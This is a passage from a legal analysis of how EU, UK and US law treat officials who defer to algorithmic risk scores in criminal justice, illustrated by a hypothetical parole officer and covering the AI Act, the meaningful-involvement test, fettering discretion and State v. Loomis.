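Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit an offence if the prediction is based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality. "Solely" here describes what the prediction is based on, whereas in the Law Enforcement Directive it describes how the decision is made. Careful human review could therefore make a decision lawful under the directive, but review alone could not make a prohibited prediction lawful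 under the Act.

The EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The exception seems to cover software that helps detectives analyse a suspect's movements when they already have a witness and a fingerprint. It would not cover software that picked out the same man from his age, address and debts before anyone suspected him. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains the principle as judging people on what they have done rather than on what someone predicts they will do.

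Helen's tool is harder to classify. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as behaviour, as a reoffending score does. Nobody doubts Ruben's involvement in his original crime, so the exception for human assessment doesn't quite fit him either. But the Act also lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending as "high-risk" systems, which officials may use under certain conditions, so legislators evidently did not mean to ban them all. A tool that relies on convictions, which are objective facts about what someone did, is probably permitted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat the word "solely" and the exception as separate questions, and a prison's lawyers would need to do the same.

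Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The article calls this automation bias, and few laws mention the problem so directly.

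Article 14 still requires fairly little. A developer could provide a warning and an override button, and the prison could train Helen and give her authority to use the button. If she then approved everything, it is not obvious that anyone would have broken the article. Research cited in Green's critique of oversight rules also suggests that being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it.

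Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people by their faces at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police if it would be disproportionate. Two officers who compared the same two faces could still repeat the mistake that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit.

The ban on certain crime predictions has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published nine days earlier, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to the *National Law Review*, the duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 December 2027. Most risk assessment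 instruments are stand-alone. For systems built into products, Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing industry body, gives a date of 2 August 2028.

The Act may not cover some of these instruments at all. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from the data it receives how to produce its outputs. A fixed table of points like the PSA's may not do this, even though an official could defer to it just as easily.

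### The British test of meaningful involvement

Until British law changed in February 2026, police and prisons could not take a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. The *Data Protection Act 2018* did not specify how much a human had to do for a decision to fall outside the rule. The Law Society's commission was concerned in 2019 that someone might rubber-stamp the output. The wording left unclear whether the rule covered Veale's example of a stop-and-search prompted by software.

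The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced those sections of the 2018 Act, and the new sections have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), guidance that the ICO, the British data protection regulator, updated this June, confirms that all the data protection changes now apply. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

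This answers the commission's concern about wording. If Helen signed Ruben's refusal without looking at his case, the law would not count the decision as human. The Act does not define "meaningful", but *Humans in the lead* (2026) advises that human review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". LOTI, a technology body for London's local councils, produced the report with the law firm Shoosmiths.

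The same reform also relaxed the rule for decisions that fail the test. Such a decision used to be unlawful unless a law authorised it. Now it is generally lawful if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the parallel change in general data protection law as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

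Decisions made without meaningful human involvement still need explicit consent or a legal basis if they use sensitive data, such as race, health or the biometric data used in facial recognition. Sensitive data do not include criminal records, so a score like OGRS, which uses age, gender and past offences, falls under the less strict rules.

Police and prisons can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation or to the carrying out of a sentence. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This second look could be useful, but the person reconsidering will usually know the score and the first decision, and may anchor on them.

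With Parliament's approval, a minister can also change the test by making regulations about which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. The regulations could require a reviewer to have read the file, or could allow a brief check for some routine decisions. If a brief check were enough, an officer might satisfy the law without having assessed anything.

### The rule against fettering discretion

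An older British rule applies whether or not data or software is involved. If Parliament gives an official a discretion, meaning a power to choose, she must actually exercise it. She may follow a policy, but she may not "fetter" her discretion by applying the policy so rigidly that she won't consider exceptions.

The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), concerned a cut-off similar to the threshold on a risk score. The government could give grants for industrial equipment, and officials had a policy of refusing any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each one cost about £20. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal. The judges said officials could have a firm rule as long as they were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and that these officials had listened.

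*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), decided a year earlier, comes even closer to deference. A company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland, and the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in practice, made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. The argument would be much the same if a risk tool took the agriculture minister's place.

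So Helen may give the tool a lot of weight, and may even start by assuming it's right. But she can't refuse to look at evidence that Ruben has a job and a room waiting for him. This rule addresses the concern about rubber-stamping better than most data protection law, because it requires an open mind and a real choice rather than just some human involvement. It doesn't help where legislators have removed the choice, as Louisiana did when it made a low score a condition of parole.

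### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

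The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group instead of him, and that COMPAS took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It thought that including sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in choosing the sentence.

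But the court restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Within these limits, a judge may use a score to help divert low-risk people from prison, assess whether supervision would work, and set its conditions.

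Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning that lists these limits and five cautions:

- The company has treated the formula as a trade secret, so the court can't see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
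- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, argues that the warning is unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because it does not tell them how strong the criticisms are, and because judges know little about such tools and feel pressure to use them. A judge who reads that "some studies" raise questions still has to guess whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it.

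The requirement for independent factors has a weakness too, because COMPAS is based largely on criminal history. The report on Loomis listed 21 answers about his past, including how often he had returned to custody while on parole. The judge cited both the score and Loomis's history, so he was partly counting the same facts twice. Someone with a high score will nearly always have a record that could justify a harsh sentence without the score. A judge who deferred to COMPAS could therefore easily find other reasons afterwards, especially when the score was highest.

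The court had some evidence of what would have happened without the score, because the trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same". But the judge's own decision was under challenge, and he may not have known how much the score had influenced him. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if COMPAS had never come up.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they use it. She complained that the court hardly understood COMPAS yet had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it. Her proposal would give an appeal court a record to check, whereas the difference between considering and relying is mostly a matter of the judge's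 private reasoning.

### State laws on sole reliance

Some American states forbid officials to base certain decisions on a tool's output alone. In Washington State, police may not use a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause, the legal ground needed for an arrest. Under Illinois's criminal procedure code, a risk assessment tool may not be the sole basis for denying someone release before trial. The Illinois rule applies only to denials, so a judge may still release someone because of a low score alone. This makes some sense if low scores are more trustworthy than high ones, as they seem to be for RisCanvi in Catalonia.

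Virginia's 2025 law is weaker than these bans, though it is often described as another one. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the bill, said he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025), a Virginia public radio report. The Virginia General Assembly considered a version under which a tool's recommendations "shall not be the sole basis" for a decision. Legislators later accepted changes from the governor, and the final law does not contain that sentence. BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025), a page on a legislation-tracking site, still has a summary with the old wording. The bill became law on 2 April 2025 and took effect on 1 July.

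The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the official responsible for a decision about bail, prosecution, sentencing, parole or correctional supervision to make it, and prohibits anyone from making such a decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". A defendant may challenge the use of a tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits, which does not seem to create a new right.

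A lawyer could argue that a judge who copies every recommendation isn't "making" the decisions. But "involvement" is a low standard without the word "meaningful", and the removal of the sentence on sole reliance would make it harder to argue that the law still forbids sole reliance. The law covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that produces recommendations or predictions, and names decision support systems specifically. It should therefore include simple formulas that might fall outside the EU's definition of AI, such as the sentencing tool that Virginia's judges have used since 2003.

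Even an explicit ban on relying solely on an algorithm's score is easy to satisfy formally. A judge who gives the score nearly all the weight and the defendant's address a little has not relied solely on the score.

### Testing 98 cases out of 100

Each of these rules applies to one decision at a time. Helen's two overrides show that she could and sometimes did depart from the tool's advice, but they do not make the refusal in Ruben's case any more of a human decision. The 60 releases also matter little, because these laws mainly concern decisions that harm someone. The relevant figure is her 38 refusals in the 40 cases where the tool advised refusal.

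An officer who read every file and usually agreed with the tool could produce that figure, but so could one who opened only two files, after lawyers telephoned about them, and signed everything else from the screen. The table shows how Ruben's refusal would probably fare in each case if every rule applied to Helen's prison. *Loomis* and the Illinois rule concern courts, so they apply only by analogy.

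| Rule | Helen read Ruben's file and agreed with the tool | Helen signed without opening the file |
|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Lawful | Unlawful, unless a national law authorises it with safeguards |
| Article 11, read as in the SCHUFA judgment | Uncertain, because 38 refusals out of 40 suggest a determining role | Unlawful, with the same exception |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Depends on the tool's design, her training and her authority | Depends on the same things |
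| UK Data Protection Act, as amended | Lawful | Lawful only with safeguards, or with a prompt human reconsideration if an exemption applies |
| Rule against fettering discretion | Lawful | Unlawful |
| *Loomis* | Lawful if she explains her other reasons | Unlawful, but hard to prove if she can cite his record |
| Virginia's 2025 law | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Ban on sole reliance, as in Illinois | Lawful | Unlawful |

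A third Helen is harder for the law to deal with. She reads the file and thinks Ruben should go home, but defers to the tool's advice and refuses him. She might well pass the tests in the Data Protection Act and in Virginia's law, because she was involved, assessed the case and had the power to change the outcome. She would fail Chief Justice Roggensack's test, since she relied on the score. She would also break the rule against fettering if she treated the tool's advice as binding, but not if she decided after some thought that it was more likely to be right than she was. Most of these rules are better at catching officials who don't look at a case than officials who look at it and then defer to the tool.

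Helen's 98% rate of agreement with the tool could at least justify an investigation. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court quoted the state's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool can't detect. If that figure were right for Helen's prisoners, an officer who spotted every such case would have about a 1 in 500 chance of disagreeing with the tool in two or fewer of 100 cases. But the 10% is a rule of thumb for a different tool, and Helen's applicants may have been unusually straightforward.

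To find out what happened in Ruben's case, an investigator would need records from the time, starting with the computer log. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires police and prisons to log who consulted personal data and when, and Britain has a similar duty. If Helen refused Ruben 40 seconds after his score appeared and never opened his file, that would be strong evidence that she did not assess his case, provided she had no paper copy. If the file stayed open for 15 minutes, that would be weaker evidence that she did, because she might have been away from her desk.

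Her written reasons would help show that she made the decision herself if they mentioned something the tool did not use as an input, such as his job offer. If she needed a manager's signature to override the tool but not to follow it, or if the prison had told her to keep overrides below 5%, her power to change the outcome was partly nominal. An investigator should also ask what led to the two overrides. If both followed a lawyer's call, Ruben, who had no lawyer, may never have had a real chance of an override.

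An experiment could measure how much the tool influences Helen in general. Suppose the prison withheld the score in a random selection of cases, and she refused 60% of the people the tool would have advised her to refuse, compared with 95% when she saw its advice. If the tool never made her more lenient with anyone in this group, it would account for about 14 of her 38 refusals. This would be good evidence that she defers to the tool, but it could not show whether Ruben was one of the 14. On these figures alone, the chance that he was would be about 37%, so a court that required him to prove that the score had probably changed his result would have to rule against him.

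He wouldn't need to prove that under every rule. The British safeguards apply to a refusal made without meaningful human involvement, even if a careful officer would also have refused him. Under *Loomis*, it matters much more whether other factors would have led to the same result.

The burden of proof differs as well. British police and prisons must be able to show that they comply with data protection law, and a prison that kept no logs and recorded no reasons would struggle to do so. In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and most of the evidence he would need is in the judge's memory.
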